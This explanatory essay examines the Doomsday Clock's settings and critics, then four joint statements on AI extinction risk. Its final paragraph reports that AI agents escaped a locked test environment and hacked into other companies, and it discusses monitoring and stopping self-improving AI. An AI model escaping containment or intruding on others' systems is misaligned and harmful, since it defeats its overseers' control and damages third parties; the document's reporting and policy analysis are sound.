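| 2010 | 6 min | 1 min back | US-Russian arms talks; Copenhagen climate deal |
| 2012 | 5 min | 1 min closer | Too little progress on nuclear weapons and climate |
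| 2015 | 3 min | 2 min closer | Climate change; new nuclear weapons programmes |
| 2017 | 2½ min | 30 sec closer | Reckless nuclear talk; disregard for expertise |
| 2018 | 2 min | 30 sec closer | Nuclear tension; inaction on climate |
| 2020 | 100 sec | 20 sec closer | Leaders reject arms control; information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 sec | 10 sec closer | Russia's war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 sec | 1 sec closer | Leaders fail to change course |
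| 2026 | 85 sec | 4 sec closer | Great-power aggression; arms control collapses |

From 1947 to the end of 1991, the Clock moved towards midnight seven times and away from it seven times. Since then, 12 of its 13 moves have been towards midnight. The exception was a one-minute move away from midnight in 2010, when the Bulletin declared that "we are poised to bend the arc of history" towards a world without nuclear weapons. The board reversed that move in 2012.

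Five of the eight moves away from midnight followed a new arms control treaty. Governments have since abandoned several of those treaties or let them lapse, so the board has had fewer of the events that used to prompt such moves.

Announcements about the Clock have also become more frequent. Rabinowitch once left the hand alone for seven years, but by the mid-2010s the board was making an announcement every January, whether or not it had moved the hand. From 2015 to 2026 it made 12 of these announcements and never moved the hand back. It moved the hand closer to midnight in seven of them and left it in place in five. A world that was becoming more dangerous would produce this record, but so would a board that finds it hard to report good news, and the record alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

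The Clock was easier to overlook when the news was good. Time's *Turning Back the Clock*, written when the hand stood at 12 minutes to midnight, reported that the clock on the Bulletin's cover had shrunk to "an inconspicuous size". The article also wrongly gave the original setting as eight minutes instead of seven.

### Smaller and smaller steps

The Clock's largest move was seven minutes, in 1991, and its smallest was one second, in 2025. The moves have shrunk mainly because the hand can't go past midnight, and by 2018 only two minutes were left. If the board had kept taking off half a minute at a time, as it did in 2017 and 2018, its fourth move after that would have brought the Clock to midnight in January 2026. In 2020 the board began to announce the time in seconds, which allowed much smaller moves.

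The moves have also become smaller as a share of the time remaining. The board cut the remaining time by 20 per cent in 2018, 17 per cent in 2020 and 10 per cent in 2023, but by only about 1 per cent in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. If the size of a move measured how much the world had worsened, the year before the 2025 announcement would have been one of the mildest in the Clock's history.

The board wanted people to draw the opposite conclusion. *Closer than ever* (2025), its statement that year, argued that the world was already so near the precipice that a move of even one second was a sign of "extreme danger". On this reading, the hand's closeness to midnight matters far more than the size of the move. Yet the statement also acknowledged that the previous year had brought "no calamitous new developments" in nuclear weapons, only the continuation or worsening of older problems. Rabinowitch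 might have seen that as a reason to leave the hand where it was. The present board seems to treat leaders' failure to reduce a danger as a reason to move it forward, since every year of delay gives a disaster another chance to happen.

### More dangers on the same dial

For 60 years the Clock was mostly, but not only, about nuclear weapons. In 1980 the Bulletin complained of a drift towards disaster "in almost all realms of social activity", including resource crises and increasingly irrational behaviour by states.

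In January 2007 the directors formally took climate change into account for the first time, as Benios noted in Scientific American. They also began to consider developments in the life sciences and other new technologies. In their statement, *5 minutes to midnight*, they called the dangers of climate change "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons. They expected it to do drastic harm over the next three to four decades, while a nuclear war could begin within minutes. By 2015 climate was "a very big driver" of the move from five minutes to three, according to the interview with the Carnegie Corporation. Scientists had persuaded the board that governments had to act at once to prevent harm that people would mostly feel in 50 to 75 years. The Clock's time had come to reflect partly how soon people must act, as well as how soon disaster might strike.

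In its *2017 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2017), the board said that one person's statements had not historically influenced the setting, especially those of someone not yet in office. It was referring to Donald Trump, who had just won the US presidential election. It also saw a danger in wavering public confidence in democratic institutions. Looking back on that year's move, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) blamed world leaders for worsening nuclear and climate threats, partly through "careless rhetoric". Information warfare also became a regular concern, because the board thinks people who can't agree on facts will struggle to deal with any of the other threats.

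These additions make it hard to compare decades. Bronson told Esquire that when the board chose two minutes in 2018, it thought the world was as dangerous as in 1953, the only earlier year with that setting. But the editors were worried about hydrogen bombs in 1953, and by 2018 the board was also counting climate change and disinformation. Adding new dangers can move the hand closer to midnight even when none of the old ones has grown.

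Between 1995 and 2007, the Clock moved from 14 to five minutes to midnight, while the number of nuclear weapons in the world fell by about a third, from more than 40,000 to about 27,000. The number of weapons is a poor measure of the risk of war, and India, Pakistan and North Korea all carried out nuclear tests in those years, which was a good reason for concern. But the Clock has only one minute hand, so people have to read the written statements to learn how much of the move was due to nuclear weapons and how much to the other dangers that had been added to its list.

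### The statement of January 2026

The board's latest statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), blames the four-second move on a "failure of leadership". It begins with nuclear weapons. Three conflicts involving nuclear powers threatened to escalate in 2025: Russia's war in Ukraine, fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American air attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June. China was adding warheads, and the United States was planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system with interceptors in space. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired nine days after the announcement. Daniel Holz, the board's chair, warned that nothing would now prevent "a runaway nuclear arms race", according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026).

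On climate, the board cited record carbon dioxide levels and 2024 as the warmest year in a 175-year record. It discussed "mirror life" more than any other biological threat. The term refers to synthetic cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural cells. In December 2024, scientists from nine countries had warned that such cells might evade normal biological controls, spread through every ecosystem and kill on a huge scale. The board also called the rise of nationalistic autocracy a "threat accelerant" that makes the other dangers harder to reverse.

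In the statement, the board treated AI mostly as something that could make the other dangers worse. It feared that people could use AI to design pathogens against which humans have no effective defence, and that AI would flood public debate with disinformation. It criticized the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety, and objected that the United States, Russia and China were building AI into their armed forces. *Disruptive technologies* (2026), a longer section, discusses recent remarks by the head of US Strategic Command, who said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons but that AI might become part of the systems that inform that decision. The board replied that relying too heavily on a system nobody can see into could be dangerous even with a human in charge.

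Neither text discusses AI that improves itself or escapes human control, the kind of danger that worried Jacob Coxon when he resigned from Anthropic that September. The 85-second setting is therefore not the board's judgment on whether AI could cause human extinction, and people who cite the Clock in that debate are relying on the authority of a board that was mainly worried about other things.

The statement ends with four sets of actions, two of which concern AI:

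- The United States and Russia should resume talks on limiting their arsenals, and all nuclear powers should refrain from explosive tests and destabilizing missile defences.
- Governments should work together to prevent the creation of mirror life and make it harder to use AI to create biological threats.
- The US Congress should reject President Trump's "war on renewable energy" and pay for rapid cuts in fossil fuel use.
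- The United States, Russia and China should discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in the command of nuclear weapons.

These requests are specific enough for anyone to check whether governments have met them, which is not true of the time on the Clock.

The next setting is due in January 2027. If the board still follows the timetable CNN described, it held its main discussion in November 2026. Before the last announcement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) sent a newsletter on 5 January that gave the event's date and hour but still showed the old setting of 89 seconds to midnight.

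## Is the Doomsday Clock a measure of danger or a call to action?

The physicist Lawrence Krauss chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors from 2009 to 2018. In January 2018, he and Rosner defended that month's move to two minutes to midnight in *We're as close to doomsday today*. Two years later, on the day the hand moved to 100 seconds, the Wall Street Journal published his argument for retiring the Clock. The blog Brane Space quotes the article at length and answers it almost paragraph by paragraph. Krauss made several complaints that other critics had been making for years, but he clearly knew how the Bulletin works.

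### A number without a unit

Krauss had already told the New Republic that the people who set the Clock discuss each question at length and converge on a number that is "frankly arbitrary", according to Gizmodo. The science writer Michael Lemonick similarly thought the Clock measured only how worried the board's members were, as he wrote in *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a January 2016 blog post for Scientific American. When he asked John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, how they decide, Mecklin replied, "We don't reveal the exact specifics." Mecklin did say he understood why people mistake the time for a calculation.

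The board relies on judgement, as doctors and juries do, but nobody could ever show one of its settings to be wrong. *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight* (Vaidyanathan, 2022) describes a Stanford undergraduate debating team that spent months on the Clock. The students agreed that the board had thought carefully, but their captain, Sarah Yribarren, concluded that it had then "put a number for the vibe". Asked for her own setting, she laughed and suggested four minutes. *The Trouble with Doomsday* (Rühle, 2017) describes a professor who had her students design their own clocks, and many chose nine, ten or eleven o'clock. No event could settle whether 100 seconds, four minutes or three hours is correct, because the board has never said what a minute stands for.

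Yribarren's team wanted a codebook showing how many seconds each event adds or removes. Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin, had told an earlier critic to familiarize himself with the "painstaking and serious process" behind the Clock. The students had each spent several hours in the Bulletin's archives trying to do that, but it was not enough.

Defenders reply that a more exact number would be worse. In *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight* (2015), Anders Sandberg, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimated the yearly risk of nuclear war. He began by treating almost any level of risk as possible, then updated on the 70 years since 1945 without a nuclear war. He got 1.4 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.036 to 5.1 per cent, so the top of the range is about 140 times the bottom. Even that range depends on assumptions, at least one of which he thought was probably wrong.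 He suggested that it might be better to call the risk "unacceptably high". In his view the Clock measures its keepers' "strong feeling of urgency", and a good doomsday prediction is useful because it directs people to fix something, even if it tells them little. Oxford Martin School's *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking* calls the Clock "not a bad symbol" because its message is vague and has no real probabilities attached.

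These are good reasons not to publish a probability, but they don't justify publishing seconds. If the most anyone can honestly say is that the risk is unacceptably high, it is hard to see what the difference between 89 and 85 seconds could mean.

### The Clock in 1962 and 1983

The Doomsday Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and then moved back to twelve. The Spectator's *What's moved the Doomsday Clock the most?* (2023) therefore remarked that the crisis was apparently "a time of optimism compared with today". President Kennedy later put the odds of the crisis leading to all-out war at between one in three and even.

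UnHerd's *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020), by the science writer Tom Chivers, retells the story of a Soviet submarine that American ships were trying to force to the surface with depth charges. The captain, who had no radio contact and thought that war might already have begun, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. His political officer agreed, which would have been enough on any other submarine in the group. But the group's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked them out of it.

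People so strongly expect a danger gauge to react to events such as the Cuban missile crisis that some wrongly remember the Clock doing so. In *The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026), a supporter of arms control who wants to drop the Clock remembered it being closest to midnight during that crisis, and added that this "made a certain kind of sense".

One of the two standard replies to why the Clock didn't move during the Cuban missile crisis is that the crisis ended too soon. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, told Kelvey (2023), in *Does the Doomsday Clock actually mean anything?*, that a single man set the Clock in 1962 and had no chance to update it in time. Chivers, a critic, accepts this. But it explains only why the Clock didn't move in October. Wargowski (2022), in *Deja Vu and Nuclear Roulette*, notes that the Bulletin ran editorials on the crisis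 from December 1962 to February 1963. In one of them, begun during the crisis, Harrison Brown wrote that "Midnight is upon us", according to a Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*. So the magazine had time to react in print, but Rabinowitch, who set the Clock, still didn't move it.

The other reply, from Rabinowitch himself, is that the Clock shows lasting levels of danger and not the ups and downs of politics. This reply is better because it explains the move to twelve minutes. The crisis scared both governments into setting up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and then agreeing to the test ban treaty. But a crisis is also evidence about the lasting level of danger. If the superpowers had one confrontation every twenty years with a one-in-three chance of war, the risk from those confrontations alone would average 1.7 per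 cent a year, which is more than Sandberg's estimate for nuclear war from all causes. The editors had chosen seven minutes in 1960 because the two sides seemed to be avoiding direct clashes. Cuba showed that this was too hopeful, so by his own definition Rabinowitch had good reason to move the hand forward after the crisis and back only after the treaty.

The Clock's record looks better for the near-misses of 1983. That September, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, because he expected a real attack to involve many more. In November, some Soviet officials feared that the NATO exercise Able Archer was cover for a real attack. The hand had been at four minutes to midnight since 1981, and the Bulletin moved it to three in January 1984.

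The Bulletin moved the Clock because the superpowers had almost stopped talking. That lack of contact was part of what made Petrov's false alarm in 1983 so dangerous, since an officer who half expects an attack is more likely to believe a screen that shows one. The Clock's keepers were right about the conditions, even though they didn't know about the false alarm, which stayed secret until after the Cold War.

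The Bulletin's editors were less lucky with other accidents on Chivers's list. American radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for an attack, a bomber crashed with two nuclear bombs on board and one came close to detonating, and a failed relay station in Colorado led commanders to ready the whole nuclear bomber force for take-off. All three happened in 1960 or 1961, soon after the Bulletin moved the hand five minutes away from midnight. Editors who work mainly from public events will miss the accidents that governments hide, and those accidents could be a large part of the risk.

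### One dial for a war and a warming climate

Lemonick pointed out that a nuclear war could devastate the world within hours, while Greenland's ice would take a century or more to melt and raise the sea by 20 feet, even in the worst case. One minute on the Clock could therefore mean anything from a day to a hundred years.

Wellerstein thinks midnight is the wrong image for climate change. In an essay for the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?* (2023), he called it a "slow disaster" with no single moment at which the world ends, and suggested that a graph of rising temperatures would represent it better. He also asked when the board would ever feel confident enough to turn the hand back if one of the dangers it counts can only get worse in our lifetimes. In Live Science's *Is the Doomsday Clock Still Relevant?* (2016), Sandberg worried that many people feel paralysed when faced with so many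 huge problems at once. They do better with smaller tasks, such as fitting nuclear weapons with devices that prevent accidental detonation.

One can reasonably combine different dangers by comparing, for example, how likely each is to kill a billion people within a century. A steady 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a war that deadly would come to about 39 per cent over a hundred years, which one could compare with a figure for climate change. But the board hasn't chosen any common scale, so readers can't tell how large a cut in emissions would make up for a new type of missile.

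A long list of dangers also makes the Clock hard to prove wrong. In January 2020 the board moved the hand to 100 seconds to midnight, mainly because of nuclear weapons and climate change. A pandemic followed within weeks, and people asked Bronson how the Clock had missed it. She replied, in Common Dreams' *Remember the threats of nuclear war and climate change?* (2020), that it hadn't. But a statement that covers enough dangers will mention most of the disasters that follow it, and a mention shouldn't count as a successful warning unless the board moved the hand because of that danger.

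Simon Beard, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has the best answer. He told Kelvey that one can treat the Clock as a measure of how world leaders are responding to global risks, not of when a catastrophe might come. He thought it was right to set the Clock so close to midnight in 2023. In his view, international relations were further from what was needed than in the Cold War, though not necessarily worse, because the world now faces more risks that no country can handle alone.

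Suppose, for illustration, that staying safe took 40 units of international cooperation in 1962 and governments managed 20, while today it takes 90 and they manage 50. Cooperation has more than doubled, but so has the need for it, and the shortfall has grown from 20 to 40. A clock that shows the shortfall should therefore stand closer to midnight now than it did during the Cuban crisis. Combining different threats in one clock is also less of a problem on this reading, because one failure to cooperate can make all of them worse.

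Beard's reading fits the 2026 statement, in which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blamed leaders for the new setting. But the Bulletin also presents the Clock as showing how close humanity is to destroying itself. Khalid, who attended one of the November meetings, describes it both ways within two sentences in *Claiming the Doomsday Clock as a Universal Tool*. The two readings would call for moving the Clock in opposite directions when leaders neglect a small danger or respond well to an enormous one, and both can happen. Someone who sees only the headline will almost certainly think the Clock shows how near catastrophe is.

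### Permanent alert

Alex Barasch argued in Slate that keeping humanity on permanent high alert helps neither policy nor science. James Ball, in the New Statesman in 2023, compared the Clock to a risk scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. His comparison is almost exact, since even in 1991, when the Clock was set to 17 minutes to midnight, about 98.8 per cent of its imaginary day had gone.

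Lemonick asked in 2016 whether the board would end up counting in seconds, and four years later it did. Wellerstein expects that counting in milliseconds would seem farcical. Alexandra Bell, who now runs the Bulletin, says "We go until midnight" in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026). Joseph Cirincione, an arms control veteran quoted in the same article, believes the world really is seconds away from nuclear catastrophe, but he fears that a Clock so close to midnight "loses its power".

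The board could halve the time left on the Doomsday Clock six more times and still have more than a second before midnight. But people would find it even harder to see a difference between three seconds and one than between 89 and 85.

Daniel Zimmer, who researches existential risk at Stanford, defended the Clock more bluntly. He told Kelvey that if the danger is constantly high, the hand should stay close to midnight, and "if we've grown psychically numb to that fact, that's on us". He is right that the board shouldn't announce good news just to keep people interested. But an alarm is useful only if people can do something different in response, and nobody can keep up an emergency response for 79 years. Katherine Pandora, the historian of science whose students drew their own clocks, told Live Science that asking one generation after another to feel a constant sense of emergency is "a contradiction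 in terms".

Krauss suggested fixing the hand permanently at, say, five minutes to midnight, as a reminder. Brane Space objected that people would take a motionless hand as a sign that they could relax, and that only movement gets attention. The claim about attention isn't quite true. In January 2016 the hand didn't move, yet the Clock was among the top trending topics on Twitter, according to Lemonick. But perhaps people paid attention because it might have moved.

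The board could also make room for later moves toward midnight by setting the hand much further back. But people would take a jump from 85 seconds to ten minutes as an announcement that the world had become much safer.

### Whose politics?

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts most prophecies of doom, has called the Clock a "dread-generating device". He considers the yearly announcement a publicity stunt that makes the world seem more dangerous than it is. The Clock's founders would have admitted that they wanted to scare people. According to Gizmodo, Rabinowitch's aim was to "frighten men into rationality".

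Conservative critics think the fear serves a political side. The Federalist's *Retire The Doomsday Clock* (2016) grants that the Clock made sense in the Cold War, but says it has since become a "kitchen sink" of worries for scientists and their liberal audiences. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) accuses the board of blaming the United States for most of the world's instability. As evidence of bias, it points out that the board did not move the hand in 2016, when North Korea tested two nuclear weapons and Barack Obama was president.

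North Korea tested a nuclear weapon about three weeks before the January 2016 announcement, and the board left the Clock's hand where it was. North Korea tested another in September, and at the next announcement the board moved the hand forward by 30 seconds. Mosher (2017), in *We're just the time it takes to make a coffee away from the Apocalypse*, gives North Korea's weapons programme and Donald Trump's rhetoric as the two most prominent reasons.

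The Clock's record shows no simple preference for Democrats. Of the 12 moves towards midnight since 1991, five came under Democratic presidents, five came under Republicans, and two came within days of Trump's inaugurations in 2017 and 2025. Over the Clock's whole history, six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republicans, including the three at the end of the Cold War in 1988, 1990 and 1991.

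The Clock's record shows a preference for arms control. Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, quotes the strategist Keith Payne, who complained in 2010 that only nuclear tests and formal arms control seemed to move the hand. Rühle thinks the board moved it back that year to encourage Obama, much as the Nobel committee had tried to do with his Peace Prize, and calls this "political advocacy". The board's hopeful language at the time makes that motive plausible.

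People who put more trust in deterrence or military force would judge the same events differently. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) argues that the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 made the world safer and should have moved the hand back. The board counted the attacks among the conflicts that could have escalated. Each side can give reasons, since bombing a nuclear programme may delay it but may also make the government more determined to get a weapon, and technical knowledge of warheads doesn't settle which effect is larger.

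Krauss made the same point as a friend of the Bulletin. He noted that the group announcing the 2020 setting included a former president of Ireland, a former UN secretary-general and only one atomic scientist. He largely agreed with their recommendations but said "this is public policy, not science", and he thought it wrong to claim the authority of atomic scientists for it. He had helped take the Clock in this direction. *Thanks to Trump, the Doomsday Clock Advances Toward Midnight* (Drollette, 2017) summarizes a New York Times article in which Krauss and David Titley said that the board had, for the first time, moved the hand largely because of one person's statements.

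It isn't clear whom the critics would put on the board instead. Heritage misses the days of Einstein and Oppenheimer. Rühle thinks that the early atomic scientists had average political instincts at best, and that a physicist who denounces deterrence is just "an activist with a university degree". The chance of nuclear war depends heavily on politics, so a board of physicists alone would be less qualified to judge it. The better answer to Krauss is to keep the policy experts and say plainly that the Clock's setting is a policy judgement.

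Some defenders accept the charge that the Clock is meant to frighten people. World Politics Review's *Apocalypse Now* (2021) says that the Clock's purpose is to instil fear, "even existential dread", in the hope of changing political behaviour. Krauss once argued that scientists should use emotional tools if that is what it takes to alert the public. Frightening people is not dishonest if the danger is real and about as large as claimed. Other supporters have answered critics less well. A letter on the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), from someone who describes himself as a long-time Harvard professor, says that Pinker "knows almost nothing about nuclear weapons", which would not show what the Clock measures even if it were true.

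Scientific American's *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns Of* (2018) makes the more unusual argument that the Clock could add to the danger. Each reset prompts many articles with images of mushroom clouds and missile parades, and people who feel threatened may be more willing to support a pre-emptive attack. This is possible, but the essay gives no example of it happening.

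### Declaring an emergency

Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet?*, interprets the Clock through securitization, a concept from international relations, rather than as a measurement. A problem becomes a security issue when someone presents it as a threat to survival that calls for exceptional action, and an audience accepts this. In Vuori's account, the Bulletin presents such a threat to all of humanity whenever it moves the hand forward, and tries to lift the emergency when it moves the hand back.

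A declaration isn't true or false in the way a thermometer reading is. When a mayor declares a flood emergency, people ask whether she has the authority and whether the situation justifies it, not what the margin of error is. If the Clock is a declaration, it doesn't matter that an artist chose the seven-minute setting, but it does matter that the board has moved the Clock back only once since 1991, because people take a declaration more seriously from someone who is also willing to end it.

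Vuori found that the scientists' arguments appealed to reason, while the Clock appealed to emotion. He doubts that an image could create a new security issue without words and institutions to support it. If he is right, the Clock can keep attention on nuclear weapons, which governments already treat as a matter of survival, more easily than it can lead them to see a new technology that way.

Bell likewise told 404 Media that the Clock is "not just a warning, it's a call to action," and she doubted that a plain statement from scientists would reach as many people. She is surely right. *Threat Level Midnight Forever* (2023), a scornful piece in The Dispatch, lists some of the headlines from that January and calls the Clock "an amazingly successful public relations stunt". Bell says that traffic to the Bulletin's website is up. Cirincione thinks the Clock is probably the most cited measure of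 nuclear risk in the world, and says that nobody who tried to create a rival came close.

Politicians cite the Clock too. In February 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, mentioned its new setting of 90 seconds to midnight in a speech to the General Assembly. When Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, opened the Glasgow climate summit in 2021, he told delegates that the Doomsday Clock stood at one minute to midnight, though it was actually at 100 seconds. The mistake made no difference to his point, which suggests that the Clock's usefulness to a speaker depends little on the time it shows.

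There is much less evidence that this attention has changed policy. Kelvey writes that too many factors were at work to say whether the Clock influenced the talks that led to the 1991 START treaty. Wellerstein's verdict on whether it has produced public outcry and radical change was "it never has", though he also thinks no single campaign has ever fixed a global problem by itself. Vaidyanathan urged the Bulletin to study systematically how the Clock affects what people think about nuclear risk. Without such a study, the Bulletin can show that people notice the Clock but not that it leads them to act.

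### A poor gauge and a worn symbol

The first three objections are enough to reject the Clock as a measure of danger. It has no unit, its setting didn't reflect the most dangerous weeks of the nuclear age, and nobody can separate the effects of the different threats on it. A symbol doesn't have to meet these standards. The skull and crossbones on a bottle of poison, for example, warns people without specifying a dose.

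Two complaints still apply to the Clock as a symbol. The first is that people can stop noticing a warning symbol they see everywhere. This may weaken a symbol more than a gauge, because a gauge that stays at a high reading is at least still correct. The second is Krauss's complaint that the Clock borrows authority from science. People listen to its keepers partly because they think scientists have measured something, and Lemonick noted that the Bulletin's way of presenting the Clock all but guarantees this misunderstanding. An announcement that it is "85 seconds to midnight" sounds like an instrument reading. A statement that, in the board's judgement, governments had handled these dangers badly for another year would be easier to defend but would probably get far fewer headlines.

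## What have joint statements on AI extinction said, and who has used them?

Since 2023, campaigners and scientists have also warned about advanced AI in four well-known joint statements. None of them includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and only one includes the word "extinction" in the passage that people signed.

| Statement | What the signers asked for | Deadline | What would show that the demand was unmet |
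|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At once, for at least six months | A lab trains a more powerful system during that time |
| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | The world treats the risk as a priority | None | Nothing definite |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists and the public agree to lift it | None | Governments allow companies to go on developing it |
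| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | A treaty on AI in nuclear command, limits on self-improving AI, ways to slow AI down, nuclear disarmament | None | No treaty, or a lab automates AI research with no way to stop it |

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write safety rules to ensure that AI systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and the letter didn't explain what test an AI model would have to pass to meet it.

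The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up the institute, a nonprofit. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signers, according to Fortune (2023), and the total later reached 31,810.

Several of the letter's most alarming lines can't turn out to be false because they are questions, such as whether we should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The signers' one testable claim was that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control the most powerful systems, but they gave no date for any disaster.

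Their demand for a pause was much easier to check. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) narrowed it further by specifying that the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. In April, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company wasn't training GPT-5, but he didn't promise a pause that outsiders could verify, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. In May, seven weeks into the proposed six-month pause, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a model it later said outperformed GPT-4. In July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

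Strictly speaking, the letter was an unmet demand rather than a false alarm. Companies have since released many models more powerful than GPT-4 and humanity has survived, but the signers never predicted a disaster within six months. They had, however, insisted that the time to act was "now", and it is hard to say that again a year later with the same force. Musk's decision to start an AI company probably did more harm to the letter's standing. He spent a great deal on the company and nothing on signing, so people had good reason to take the company as the better guide to what he believed.

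Tegmark told the Guardian that September that he had not expected the companies to stop. He thought the letter had made it respectable to talk about a fear that many people had kept to themselves. That is an achievement, but it is awkward for a warning if its organizer did not expect anyone to do what it asked.

### What 22 words can hold

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* took the opposite approach. Each part of its single 22-word sentence leaves something unspecified.

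The opening words, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", presuppose a risk but don't give its size, so someone who puts it at one in a thousand can sign next to someone who puts it at one in two. The signers call for reducing the risk to be "a global priority" but don't say who should act or what they should do. They place the risk "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without saying how it ranks against them. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's press release went beyond what the signers had agreed to by describing the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

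The statement was deliberately vague. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that he kept it short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. Some of the industry leaders who signed had previously expressed their concerns only in private. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the introduction was more than twice as long as the statement. The introduction gives "common knowledge" as one of its aims, an effect Eliezer Yudkowsky credits to fire alarms.

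Short statements attract more signers because each added claim gives someone a reason not to sign. Suppose that 80 per cent of experts would accept any given claim, and that accepting one claim makes them no more likely to accept another. A statement with one claim could then attract 80 per cent of them, but a statement with five claims could attract only 33 per cent. The drop would be smaller in practice, because experts who accept one claim tend to be more likely to accept the others.

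People learn less from each signature when a statement is vague enough for almost every expert to sign. Suppose 95 per cent of experts would sign a vague sentence if the evidence of danger were strong, and 80 per cent would sign it even if the evidence were weak. One expert's signature then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Now suppose the statement put the chance of extinction within 20 years at one in ten or higher, and that 40 per cent would sign if the evidence were strong but only 5 per cent if it were weak. Far fewer experts would sign, but each signature would have a likelihood ratio of 8.

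These figures are invented, and nobody can work out the real ones from a list of signers, because it doesn't show how many people declined. A survey that asks a whole field the same question is a better guide to how common a view is. The list does show who was willing to be named. More than 350 people signed at first, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. The signers also included professors from Chinese universities and a Russian AI researcher, the kind of mix across rival countries that Bertrand Russell had wanted in 1955. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact and labelled each signer as either an AI scientist or another notable figure. It put Altman in the second group.

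The company heads were the most newsworthy signatories because they agreed that the technology they were selling might kill everyone, whereas people expect campaigners to warn about a technology.

### A ban, a declaration and a request for brakes

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It mentions extinction only at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete.

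Because this demand has no deadline, it can't expire as the pause did. But the signers didn't say who would decide whether scientists agree, or how much public support counts as strong. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the organizers' own poll found 64 per cent in favour of their position and 5 per cent in favour of the status quo. The line is also hard to enforce, since a company could keep building stronger systems and learn only afterwards that it had crossed it.

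The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement's website has shown 71,390 signatures, of which 5,000 came from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a page that the institute updated after March 2026 gives 134,015. Prince Harry's signature is some evidence of public support for the ban, but not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. As a measure of public support, an ordinary person's signature counts for as much as a scientist's.

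The Rome Declaration of July 2026 is by far the longest of the four. It came out of a three-day meeting at the papal estate of Castel Gandolfo. Pugwash, the movement that grew out of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, helped organize the meeting. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) makes requests under six headings. It asks AI developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to accept legal liability if the models don't follow them. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and says an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. It also asks governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of AI possible through shared methods such as verification.

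Their most specific request on AI concerns "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design better AI systems without human help. They ask that no organization start this, and no government allow it, without a way to monitor the systems and stop them if necessary. This condition is harder to check than it sounds, because a lab can wrongly believe that its systems are under control. On 21 July, five days after the signing, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

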